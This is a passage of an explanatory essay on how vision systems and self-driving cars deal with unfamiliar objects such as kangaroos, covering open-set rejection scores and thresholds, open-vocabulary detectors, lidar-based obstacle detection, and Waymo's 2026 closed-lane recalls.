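Softmax and the average gap flag only the upright kangaroo as unfamiliar. The energy score makes the upright kangaroo look slightly more familiar than the other one, because it partly fits two known classes. Real images usually mix the two patterns. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that unfamiliar images tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the remaining classes, which is why several quite different scores work to some extent.

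### Better classifiers reject better

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that networks that are more accurate on their known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on some of the classes in standard image collections and tested them on the rest. They measured rejection by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Across datasets and methods, accuracy on known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Among networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, the correlation was 0.63 when the unknown classes were very different from the known ones and 0.88 when they were similar.

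Vaze and colleagues then improved the softmax baseline just by training the classifier for more epochs, with more varied image distortions and softer target labels. The table shows AUROC on two of their tests.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 unknown) | TinyImageNet (20 known, 180 unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold, earlier training | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| Softmax threshold, better training | 90.1% | 82.7% |
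| Largest logit, better training | 93.6% | 83.0% |

Most of the gain came from the training rather than the change of score. The resulting method matched or beat much more elaborate systems. When Vaze and colleagues gave the best of those systems the same training, its average AUROC was 0.03 percentage points below that of the largest logit, practically a tie.

This supports the first view by showing that adding a rejection option takes little extra work, since a good ordinary classifier already computes most of what rejection needs. But if rejection improves mainly because the classifier does, then the missing option explains only part of the failure, and the rest depends on what the network has learned.

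Similarity matters more than the number of unknown classes. Scheirer and colleagues had measured the difficulty of a task by its openness, which depends only on counts of classes:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

If a system has learned eight classes, must recognise all eight and meets 100 in use, its openness is 62 per cent, regardless of how closely the other 92 resemble the eight it knows. In the ImageNet tests, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points when the number of unknown classes rose from 1,000 to 10,000. It fell by 5 to 6 points when the unknown classes were chosen to resemble the known ones, reaching 72.8 per cent with the largest logit as the score. For bird species, it fell from 88.3 to 79.3 per cent when the unknown birds shared more features with the known ones, such as bill shape.

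### The 2024 comparison

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tested how much the choice of method matters when unknown objects are hard to reject. They combined three ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its output, and ran all 15 combinations on three sets of ImageNet classes. In the set where unknowns were easiest to reject, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown ones were things like vehicles and food. In the hardest set, known and unknown classes came from the same broad groups.

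The table shows the share of known images that each system accepted and named correctly, with the threshold set to accept 10 per cent of the unknown images.

| Method | Unknowns very different | Unknowns similar |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection (all unknowns get through) | 68% | 78% |
| Largest softmax | 55% | 54% |
| Largest logit | 66% | 52% |
| OpenMax | 62% | 55% |
| OpenMax with entropic training | 67% | 57% |

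When the unknowns were vehicles and food, the better methods rejected nine in ten of them and still classified the dogs almost as well. When the unknowns resembled the known classes, every method lost about 20 percentage points or more, and none improved much on the softmax threshold from 2016. A kangaroo is closer to the second case for a system that has learned to recognize deer.

In the last row, the network also trained on images from unwanted classes, with a penalty unless it gave every known class the same probability. Bisgin and colleagues call this entropic open-set training, and they compared it with the most common approach, which is to put all the unwanted images into one extra "garbage" class. The garbage class did worse throughout. Both approaches work best on unwanted things that developers foresaw. With the softmax threshold set to let through 1 per cent of unwanted images,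 the network with entropic training correctly named 60 per cent of the dogs when the unwanted images came from classes it had trained on. It named 41 per cent when they came from new classes, even though those classes were less like dogs.

Bisgin and colleagues also warn against AUROC, because it measures only how well a score separates known images from unknown ones, not whether the system names the known ones correctly. In the dog test with ordinary training, the largest logit had an AUROC of 97 per cent and OpenMax had 92 per cent. Yet when 1 per cent of unknown images were accepted as known, the system correctly named 55 per cent of the dogs with OpenMax and 50 per cent with the largest logit.

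### An open-set detector from 2026

A car's software has to find objects as well as name them. Detectors typically propose many overlapping boxes around each object and judge every box separately, so some boxes around a kangaroo may be labelled "deer" and others "unknown". *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes OCSI-Net, a detector that makes one decision for all the boxes around an object.

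OCSI-Net links any two boxes whose shared area is at least 60 per cent of the area they cover together, and treats each chain of linked boxes as one object. It crops that region, masks everything outside the boxes and passes the result to DINOv3, a large general-purpose image network. A small added layer turns DINOv3's features into logits for the known classes. OCSI-Net rescales these logits to a fixed overall length, so that the score depends on their pattern rather than their size, and computes ln Σ exp(ℓ_k), the energy score with its sign reversed. If the score reaches a threshold, the detector treats the object as known and drops any "unknown" labels in the group. Otherwise it drops the known-class labels. During training, OCSI-Net gives extra weight to boxes that only partly overlap an object, where the decision between known and unknown is least stable.

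Tang and colleagues tested OCSI-Net on animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs, leaving some types in each group out of training. The table compares OCSI-Net with OpenDet, the detector it builds on, using average precision, a score that combines finding objects with labelling them correctly.

| Test | Known: OpenDet | Known: OCSI-Net | Unknown: OpenDet | Unknown: OCSI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
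| Animals | 36.9 | 42.2 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| Vehicles | 38.7 | 42.5 | 14.4 | 19.8 |
| Birds | 63.3 | 63.4 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| Traffic signs | 51.8 | 51.3 | 9.9 | 13.0 |

Scores on unknown objects improved in every test, while scores on known objects barely fell. An older detector, FCOS, still scored higher on unknown animals, at 41.8, but only 30.3 on known animals. The test is also easier than real road conditions because every unknown object belongs to a broad group that the detector is already looking for. The test includes new animals, for example, but not fallen mattresses.

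### Where to put the threshold

Each of these methods ends with a threshold, which developers usually set using only familiar images. They score familiar images held back from training and choose the value that accepts 95 per cent of them. They then report the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, cut that share from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent in one test by widening the gap between the softmax scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

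This procedure fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent but not the miss rate, which depends on which unknown objects turn up. Developers who have some labelled unknowns can tune the threshold on those instead. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, did so for NAN-SPOT, a detector meant for driving. For each of 21 thresholds between 0 and 1, they measured accuracy on known objects and the share of unknown objects found, divided each figure by its best value and added the two. The sum was highest at 0.25. That threshold was also best on a separate test set, where the detector found 39 per cent of the unknown objects. Giving the two figures equal weight is a judgement about how much each matters, and a carmaker might well weigh them differently.

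Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to guarantee the detection rate without labelled unknowns. Dietterich was one of the team, and the insect survey was their motivating case. They need two collections: a clean one that contains only known classes, and an unlabelled one from the field in which a fraction α of the items are novel. A detector gives every item a novelty score. Let F_0(x), F_m(x) and F_a(x) be the shares of clean, field and novel items that score x or less. The field collection is a mixture, so

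F_m(x) = (1 − α) F_0(x) + α F_a(x)

and therefore

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α) F_0(x)) / α

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured or assumed. Suppose a tenth of the field insects are novel, and that 95 per cent of the clean items and 86 per cent of the field items score below some value. Then F_a is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 5 per cent, so a threshold at that value catches the other 95 per cent of the novel insects, even though nobody has identified any of them.

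With limited data these shares are only estimates, so Liu and colleagues work out how many items make them reliable. If the algorithm aims to miss a share q of novel items, it will miss at most q + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when each collection contains more than

n = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

items. The guarantee holds however poor the detector is, but a poor detector pays for it in false alarms. On six standard datasets, with a target of 95 per cent detection, false-alarm rates ran from 3.6 to 26.9 per cent.

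The assumptions are easier to meet in a stream than on a road. Developers must know α or an upper limit on it, and overstating α by up to one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by as much as 34 points. Future novel items must also come from the same distribution as the novel items in the field collection, so a collection from Swedish roads would guarantee nothing about kangaroos. The number of items needed also grows roughly with 1/α². For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7.9 million items in each collection if a tenth of the field items are novel, and about 8.7 trillion if one in 10,000 is novel. Liu and colleagues found that the formula overstates the number needed, but hardly by enough to make the rare case practical.

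### A hundred novel objects in a million

The rarity of novel objects also causes problems after the threshold is set. Suppose a car's software processes 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are novel, and its detector flags 95 per cent of the novel objects but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Those rates would be excellent by the standards of the tests above.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
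|---|---|---|
| 100 novel objects | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 familiar objects | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 95 of 50,090 alarms are genuine, or about one in 527. For half of them to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. A car that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, and this worry led Volvo to require recognition before braking.

Defenders of rejection reasonably reply that a car judges an object from more than one frame. Suppose it tracks each object over five frames and raises an alarm only if the object looks novel in at least four. If the errors in different frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would drop from 5 per cent to 0.003 per cent and the detection rate would rise to 97.7 per cent. The million objects would then produce about 98 genuine alarms and 30 false ones.

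Errors in successive frames are not independent, though. A cyclist towing a strange trailer looks strange in all five frames. If 1 per cent of familiar objects look novel in every frame, about 10,000 false alarms remain however long the car tracks them. Tracking removes errors caused by a bad angle or a passing shadow, so how much it helps depends on how many of the errors have such causes.

Whether to act on an alarm also depends on how much harm a false one does. With 526 false alarms for every genuine one, acting is worthwhile if a miss does more than 526 times as much harm as a false alarm. Emergency braking on a motorway would probably fail that test, but easing off the accelerator for a second might pass it if the alternative is occasionally hitting a large animal at full speed. Bendale and Boult suggest other responses that do little harm, such as consulting a different sensor or sending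 the image to a person who can label it for later training. In the insect survey, a false alarm takes a few minutes of an entomologist's time, and the answer isn't urgent.

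## The second view: classifiers lack wide enough experience

A rejection rule has to pick out the 100 novel objects in a million. On the second view, developers should try to make fewer of those objects novel by training the model on a wider range of data. A kangaroo is novel to a model trained on Swedish roads, but familiar to one trained on Australian footage or on pictures from the web. If wider training made 90 of the 100 objects familiar, the rule would have to catch only the other ten.

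This view is plausible because human drivers rely on experience from outside driving. A Swede on a first trip to Australia recognises a kangaroo at once from picture books and television, despite never having met one on a road. If a detector is trained only on KITTI's eight classes, its training includes no such exposure. Naming the animal is also more useful than labelling it "unknown", because the software can then apply whatever developers have recorded about how that animal moves.

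### Kangaroos on the Monaro Highway

In Australia, developers treat the kangaroo as an ordinary training category. Transport for NSW, the New South Wales transport agency, is testing a roadside warning system on the Monaro Highway, where most collisions with wildlife involve kangaroos, wombats and deer. *AI-Assisted Roadside Signage Trial to Reduce Wildlife Vehicle Collisions* (Ravallion, 2026) describes how thermal and optical cameras feed an AI model trained to detect animals on or near the road. When the model detects one, an electronic sign warns drivers to slow down. In March 2025, the NSW Government had announced plans in *Wildlife protection at the heart of road technology trials* to train cameras at a site in western Sydney to identify kangaroos, koalas and wombats. By August 2026, the Monaro Highway trial was under way on a 300-metre stretch near Michelago, according to Lady Freethinker,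 an animal-advocacy group.

The agency's main question is whether the signs reduce collisions. That depends on drivers as well as on the model, so fewer collisions would be only indirect evidence of how well the model recognizes kangaroos. Recognition is also easier from a fixed camera than from a moving car, because the background hardly changes. Still, nothing about kangaroos themselves seems to prevent a classifier from recognizing them.

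### Learning from captions

Training a system one species at a time still requires someone to choose the species. Image-text training largely avoids this because the web holds a huge number of captioned pictures, which cover far more things than any developer would list.

CLIP, the image-text model behind several of the camera-trap classifiers described earlier, contains two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. During training, the system takes a large batch of images with their captions and computes a similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j. It then converts the similarities into probabilities with softmax:

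p_ij = exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_m exp(s_im/τ)

The temperature τ controls how heavily the formula weights the closest caption. The penalty is the same as for an ordinary classifier, with the true caption in place of the correct label. A matching penalty applies when the system must find the right image for a caption.

Suppose one caption in the batch is "kangaroo beside the highway at dusk" and another is "red deer at the edge of a forest". To keep the penalty low, the image network needs features that distinguish the two animals, so a feature for a thick tail becomes useful. The deer-cyclist-pedestrian classifier's training did not reward learning such a feature.

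The text network also replaces the fixed list of categories. An ordinary classifier learns its weights for each category from labelled images. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), a paper on robot perception, describes an early open-vocabulary detector, ViLD, that gets its weights from words instead. ViLD puts each category name into a template sentence, passes the sentence through CLIP's text network, and uses the resulting vector as the weights for that category. Adding a category then requires a new phrase but no new training images.

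### One query, step by step

An open-vocabulary detector finds objects that match whatever text description it is given. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), which tests how such detectors respond to wording, defines one as a function D(I, p). The function takes an image I and a prompt p and returns a set of boxes, each with a text label and a confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose the image shows a kangaroo and a cyclist on a road, and the prompt lists "kangaroo", "deer", "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The text network turns each phrase into vectors. The image network then processes the picture, and the detector proposes candidate regions and compares each one with every phrase. It labels each candidate with the best-matching phrase and drops any whose best score is below a threshold. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) describes the comparison step for a detector based on Grounding DINO, a widely used design.

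For the region around the kangaroo, the scores might look like this:

| Prompt | Kangaroo | Deer | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Output at threshold 0.3 | Output at threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes "kangaroo" | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 | "kangaroo" | "kangaroo" |
| Omits "kangaroo" | – | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 | "deer" | nothing |

An open-vocabulary detector can only label objects with the categories named in its prompt. If nobody included "kangaroo", the detector either misnames the animal or misses it, even if its image network has all the features needed to recognise one. *NEST* (2026), which presents a method for finding unknown objects, makes this objection, noting that open-vocabulary detection suits targets that the user knows in advance.

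*The Cost of Omission* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often detectors mislabel objects that are left out of the prompt. The researchers used 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and prompted detectors with only eight of its 80 classes at a time. In one photograph, a large version of Grounding DINO labelled an omitted vase a "bowl", with a score of 0.294. Across all the photographs, it made about 52 such errors per 100 omitted objects, and another detector, LLMDet-L, made about 58. The evaluation kept any detection that scored above 0.05, so a stricter threshold would probably leave some of these objects undetected instead of mislabelled.

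The table above keeps the deer score at 0.34 in both rows, which is too simple for detectors like these, because they mix the text into their image processing. Leaving out a name therefore also changes how they represent the object. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing an object's name from the text while keeping the permitted answers the same. The object was then about 16 percentage points more likely to be given a wrong name than when they removed the name of something absent from the picture. Detectors that process the image separately from the text lost little accuracy when the prompt was short.

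A second model can supply the missing names. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to compare each photograph with 1,203 names and added the eight best matches to the prompt as context. The detector could still report only the classes the user had asked for. Errors on unnamed objects fell from 52 to 10 per 100 for Grounding DINO and from 58 to 24 for LLMDet-L. Other detectors need no prompt because they compare every object with a built-in vocabulary. *Identifying the Unknown* describes one such vocabulary with 4,585 entries.

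There is still a list, but it is hundreds of times longer than KITTI's. Developers can also add broad phrases such as "animal", which would cover a kangaroo even if no one had thought to list kangaroos. These tests used household and street photographs rather than recordings from cars, so they are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how often a car would make them.

### Teaching a camera to detect cassowaries

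Open-vocabulary models can also train smaller detectors. The Monaro trial builds on a Queensland trial involving cassowaries, which are large flightless birds. Shan, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Performance Testing of a LAARMA*, started with little cassowary footage, and the small detector they chose, YOLOv8, had no cassowary category. Open-vocabulary models could find the birds but needed too much computing power for a solar-powered roadside unit.

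They therefore ran a large open-vocabulary model on a cloud server to make training data. The model found cassowaries in pictures from the web, and a second program cut out their outlines. The team pasted the cut-outs into photographs of the roadside, blurred the edges and trained a small detector, YOLOv8, on the results. Once the camera was in place, it sent selected images back to the server, where the large model labelled any cassowaries. The team then retrained the small detector on those images and repeated the process.

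The table shows how often successive versions detected a cassowary in test images, averaged over sightings. The team set each version's threshold so that no more than 0.4 per cent of test images without cassowaries triggered a false alarm.

| Version | Within 100 m | 100 to 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2024 (pasted images only) | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 20 March | 32.3% | 6.9% |
| 17 April | 71.3% | 25.7% |
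| 26 April | 73.7% | 29.9% |
| 18 June | 78.5% | 30.0% |

The complete system did better than you would expect from these figures, because it had several cameras and many frames in which to detect each bird. In a 62-day trial, the 26 April version detected cassowaries in 194 of 200 sightings and raised 59 false alarms.

Most of the improvement between versions came from field data, which is good evidence that the first version failed because it lacked suitable examples. But the test images came from the same stretch of road as most of the training images, so the detector might do much worse elsewhere, as the camera-trap classifiers did. The team also knew from the start which animal it wanted to find. Griffith University's *AI technology detects real time koala crossing in first for field* (2026) describes a similar koala project, which used footage from 2022 to help train a road-sign system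 that later detected a koala crossing in real time.

### Fleets and simulated elephants

A company with many cars on the road can run the same cycle on a larger scale. The cars record what they encounter, software selects the unusual recordings, and developers label these and retrain the model. If one car records an unfamiliar animal, the next update can help every car in the fleet recognize it.

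Some things are too rare for even a large fleet to encounter often. Waymo (2026) announced in *The Waymo World Model* that its taxis had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. Over that distance, a fleet would encounter an animal 20 times on average if it appears once in 10 million miles. For an animal that appears once in a billion miles, the chance of even one encounter is about 18 per cent. A fleet that drives only in American cities will also encounter few kangaroos, however far it travels.

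Waymo says that a simulator trained only on a company's own road data learns from "limited experience". Its World Model is instead built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe the scene they want in words or rearrange the road users in it. They can also replay a real encounter with the car driving differently, for example to check whether it could safely have kept going instead of giving way.

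Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car. In the elephant scene, the simulator combines what it learned about elephants from ordinary video with what it learned about lidar from Waymo's cars. It can therefore generate lidar data for an animal the fleet has never encountered. The second view relies on this kind of transfer.

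Waymo doesn't report whether these scenes improved its cars' driving. The cassowary detector's 4.2 per cent is a reason to be slightly cautious about artificial images, but Waymo's scenes are far more sophisticated than pasted cut-outs. Motion may be harder to get right than appearance. A simulated kangaroo that trotted like a deer would give the car misleading practice at predicting a kangaroo's path. Someone also has to think of asking for an elephant, just as someone has to put "kangaroo" in a detector's prompt. Engineers could work through a list of every large land animal, but they couldn't list new kinds of vehicle that haven't appeared yet.

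### Features without a name

Dietterich argued in 2024 that broad training can help even with objects missing from the training data. His example is the Onewheel, a self-balancing board with a single large wheel in the middle. The rider stands upright like a pedestrian but can travel about as fast as a cyclist, so a car that mistakes the rider for a pedestrian could mispredict the rider's movement.

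Suppose a narrowly trained network has three features, for an upright body, four legs and a pair of wheels. A pedestrian and a Onewheel rider both produce the values (1, 0, 0), so no novelty score computed from these features can separate them. A broadly trained network might also have a feature for a board underfoot, learned from skateboards, and one for a single wheel, learned from unicycles. The pedestrian is now (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the rider is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), so the distance between them grows from 0 to √2. A novelty score could now flag the rider, even though the network has no class for the Onewheel.

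Dietterich suggests getting such features by training on all available data, adding synthetic images, and altering pictures with rotations, noise and artificial rain or snow. He expects the resulting model to be able to represent nearly everything its designers know about, but not everything that could exist. He also warns that the knowledge large models acquire may be unreliable.

This argument makes the first two views partly compatible. A rejection rule needs features that distinguish new objects from familiar ones, and broad training may provide them. That would also explain why Vaze and colleagues found that better classifiers tend to be better at rejecting unfamiliar objects.

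### What the view predicts

If the second view is right, more varied training data should reduce errors on unfamiliar objects, even if developers change nothing else in the system. More pictures of the same things do not necessarily help, as the camera-trap results showed.

Training on cassowaries makes a detector better at finding cassowaries, but this view also predicts that training on many kinds of animals and vehicles will reduce its mistakes on kinds it has never encountered. Evidence against this prediction would be an error rate on unfamiliar kinds that stopped falling as the training data grew more varied, or a broadly trained model that labeled the Onewheel rider a pedestrian as confidently as a narrowly trained one did.

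## The third view: safety should not depend on recognition

The third view is that a car should be safe even when its classifier is wrong. A driver who sees a dark shape on the road at night brakes before knowing whether it is a kangaroo or a mattress. To brake in time, the driver only needs to know that something solid is in the way and how far away it is, and a car can determine both without classifying the object.

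Engineers who take this view also expect the car's own defences to fail sometimes, so they count the limits on where it drives and the people who investigate its mistakes as part of what keeps it safe.

### Measuring distance without a name

Lidar sends out short pulses of laser light and times their echoes. If an echo returns after time t, the object that reflected it is at range

r = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from 20 m away takes about 133 nanoseconds. Since the lidar also records the direction of each pulse, every echo gives a point in three-dimensional space. The calculation doesn't depend on what the object is or whether it is touching the ground.

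A measured range would therefore avoid the ground-contact error, which put a hopping kangaroo at 31 m when it was 20 m away. If a lidar is 1.4 m above the road, the same height as the camera in that example, the range to the animal's feet is √(20² + 1.4²), or 20.05 m, when it stands on the road. When its feet are 0.5 m in the air, the range is √(20² + 0.9²), or 20.02 m, a difference of only 3 cm.

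Radar times radio echoes in the same way and also measures speed. An echo from an approaching object returns at a higher frequency. The shift is 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f is the transmitted frequency and c is the speed of light. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 110 km/h shifts the echo by about 15.7 kHz. The radar would show the kangaroo closing at about 110 km/h throughout the hop, even while the camera's estimates made it seem to move away.

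But Volvo's cars had radar, so a range sensor alone is evidently not enough. Radar measures an object's direction only roughly, and it picks up strong echoes from bridges, signs and metal plates in the road. Many driver-assistance systems therefore ignore some echoes until a camera confirms them, which makes braking depend on recognition again. Under the third view, the car must act on a measured obstacle without waiting to classify it.

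Lidar can often supply enough detail for that. Beams spaced 0.1 degrees apart are about 17 cm apart at 100 m, so a kangaroo 1.5 m tall and half a metre wide returns roughly 25 points. That may be too few to identify the species, but it is plenty to show that something is there. A car travelling at 110 km/h needs about 82 m to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², so it could stop in time. Fog, heavy rain and dark surfaces all reduce the number of points.

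### Occupancy grids and unnamed obstacles

Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed the occupancy grid in the 1980s for robots that used sonar. It divides the space around a vehicle into small cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. When a lidar pulse returns from a cell, the grid raises that cell's probability and lowers the probability for the cells the pulse crossed. The cells behind the object remain unknown.

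The usual method stores L = ln(P/(1 − P)), called the log-odds, because the software can then combine readings by addition:

L_new = L_old + ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the cell is full given the new reading alone. Suppose a cell starts at 50 per cent, so L is 0, and each echo from it has p = 0.7. Each echo adds 0.85 to L, and after three echoes P is 93 per cent. If the next pulse passes through the cell, with p = 0.4, P falls only to 89 per cent. One stray reading therefore can't erase an obstacle. The addition assumes that errors in different readings are independent, so a persistent fault, such as a dirty lens, can produce a value of P that is close to 0 or 100 per cent but wrong.

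Class-agnostic obstacle detection finds objects by the space they occupy. The software removes the points on the road surface, groups nearby remaining points and draws a box around each group. It then tracks each box from frame to frame to get its speed. The planner, which chooses the car's path, adds a margin around every box and rejects any path that crosses one. A classifier can also name each object, which helps predict how it will move. If the classifier labels a kangaroo as a deer, the prediction may be wrong, but the planner still rejects paths that cross the animal's box.

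That guarantee is weaker when a car has only cameras. A network can learn to predict filled space from images, but because it learns from examples, it can also fail on unfamiliar objects, as MonoDepth did with the pasted fridge and dog. Even a perfect grid marks a drifting plastic bag as filled, so a car that doesn't classify objects will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

### Limits on where the car drives

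An operational design domain is the set of places, speeds and conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. A company whose cars have never encountered kangaroos could exclude country roads at dusk from that domain, but only if someone has thought of kangaroos, or at least of large animals.

A speed limit is more general. On the same assumptions as before, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 21 m to stop instead of 82 m, whether or not the object in front of it is on anyone's list. Lower speed also gives the sensors more time and makes any remaining collision less severe. But it makes taxi trips longer, and a very slow car is itself a hazard on a motorway.

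Remote assistance covers some of the situations that the domain doesn't exclude. When a car can't determine how to proceed, it stops or slows and sends its camera images to a person, who answers a question or suggests a route. This works for a strange object blocking a street, but a car travelling at 110 km/h will reach a kangaroo 20 m ahead in two-thirds of a second, too soon for a person to help. The car must also detect that it needs help, so remote assistance depends partly on the kind of novelty detection that the first view calls for.

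### A standard for hazards nobody has listed

Most safety engineering deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. But a car can misidentify a kangaroo even when every part works as designed. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 to address this kind of danger, using the term "safety of the intended functionality".

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, developers change the design or restrict where the car drives, then test the result. They can't do this for scenarios they don't know about, so they search for those with simulation, varied test driving and analysis of the system's weaknesses. Before release, developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and afterwards they must keep monitoring cars in use. A hopping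 kangaroo was an unknown hazardous scenario for a team that had tested only with moose, and became known when the team went to Australia.

Philip Koopman, an engineer specialising in automated vehicle safety, argues that the search may never get close to finishing. That depends on how the remaining surprises are distributed. Two hypothetical fleets each encounter one surprise per million miles. The first fleet's surprises come from ten kinds of event and the second's from 10,000, all equally common within each fleet. Engineers fix each kind perfectly after its first appearance.

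| | Ten kinds | 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind appears | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Kinds fixed after 100 million miles | 10 | About 100 |
| Surprises per million miles after that | Fewer than 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The second team has fixed ten times as many problems but made its cars only about 1 per cent better. Koopman calls this a heavy tail. Nobody knows how closely real roads resemble the conditions the second fleet faces, but real surprises are surely a mixture that includes some common kinds well worth fixing.

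A heavy tail of rare objects is a strong reason to want protection that doesn't depend on identifying them, since a lidar measures a rare kind of object as well as a common one. The heavy tail is also a problem for the third view's outer defences, because incident reviews and software recalls fix one kind of failure at a time, just as adding training data does.

### Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows these outer defences at work. Waymo reported the first incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its operations tracked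 and responded to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and on 8 June decided on a recall. Because the company owns the cars, this meant sending them new software. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more priority over other freeway hazards and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

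Waymo's cars drove into coned-off lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened after that fix. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an entry by three cars to 5 November, before the update. If this is the same event, the recall documents probably give the more reliable date, because they draw on Waymo's own records.

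Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In effect, the regulator removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain. Waymo then paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other cities where it offered it (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

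On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One covered police directing traffic by hand, and the company had already finished that update. The other covered closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo still had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. The California restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

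Reports disagree about the size of the November recall. Rivers puts it at 4,488 vehicles, with both fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gave 3,871. The June filing gave the same number but covered only fifth-generation systems capable of driverless freeway driving, so the report probably reused the older figure. A third number, nearly 3,000, comes from a separate NHTSA inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

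No one was hurt in any of the closed-lane incidents. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no collisions in the 13 spring incidents, and Claims Journal reports none in the autumn. But 24 entries into closed lanes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If each entry had a 12 per cent chance of ending in a crash, 24 entries would still pass without one about one time in 20. That calculation treats the entries as independent, but several happened on the same day, so the evidence is weaker still.

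The case also shows a limit of measuring which space is occupied. A lane closed with cones is mostly empty, and so is the gap between two cones. An occupancy grid could be correct in every cell and still show the closed lane as the clearest path ahead. The cars needed to recognize that a row of cones marks a closed lane, as well as detect where each cone stood.

### The organisation as part of the system

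In Waymo's case, people found and contained the problem. Dietterich draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that this is normal. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson treats a machine and the organisations that build, run and regulate it as a single system with many levels, each with its own controller. For an automated car, Dietterich lists the AI controller, the driver, a safety monitor, the team that updates the software and government regulators. Waymo's robotaxis have no driver, but the company has remote assistants, a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board above the committee.

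New situations, budget cuts and rule changes all disturb such a system, which tends to drift toward the edge of what is safe. Some level of the system has to detect and correct the drift, and Dietterich says that only the humans do this at present. If he is right, asking whether the car alone can handle an unfamiliar object leaves out the people, who do most of the adapting.

How well people do it depends on their habits. Dietterich cites research by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts on high-reliability organisations, which manage dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their staff assume the system has failure modes nobody has seen yet, and they treat a near miss as evidence of one. They distrust simple explanations. In a crisis, authority passes to whoever can solve the problem, regardless of rank.

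By that standard Waymo's record is mixed. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating after the first car on 11 April, without waiting for five more. According to the filing, the committee first met to discuss the subject on 20 April. Koopman also argues that Waymo has now kept driving with quick fixes that later proved inadequate for three problems: flooded roads, stopped school buses and construction zones. Koopman wrote this in June, and the November incidents strengthen the criticism. In Waymo's favour, the company twice took its cars off freeways before anyone was hurt.

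### Near misses and limits drawn from known hazards

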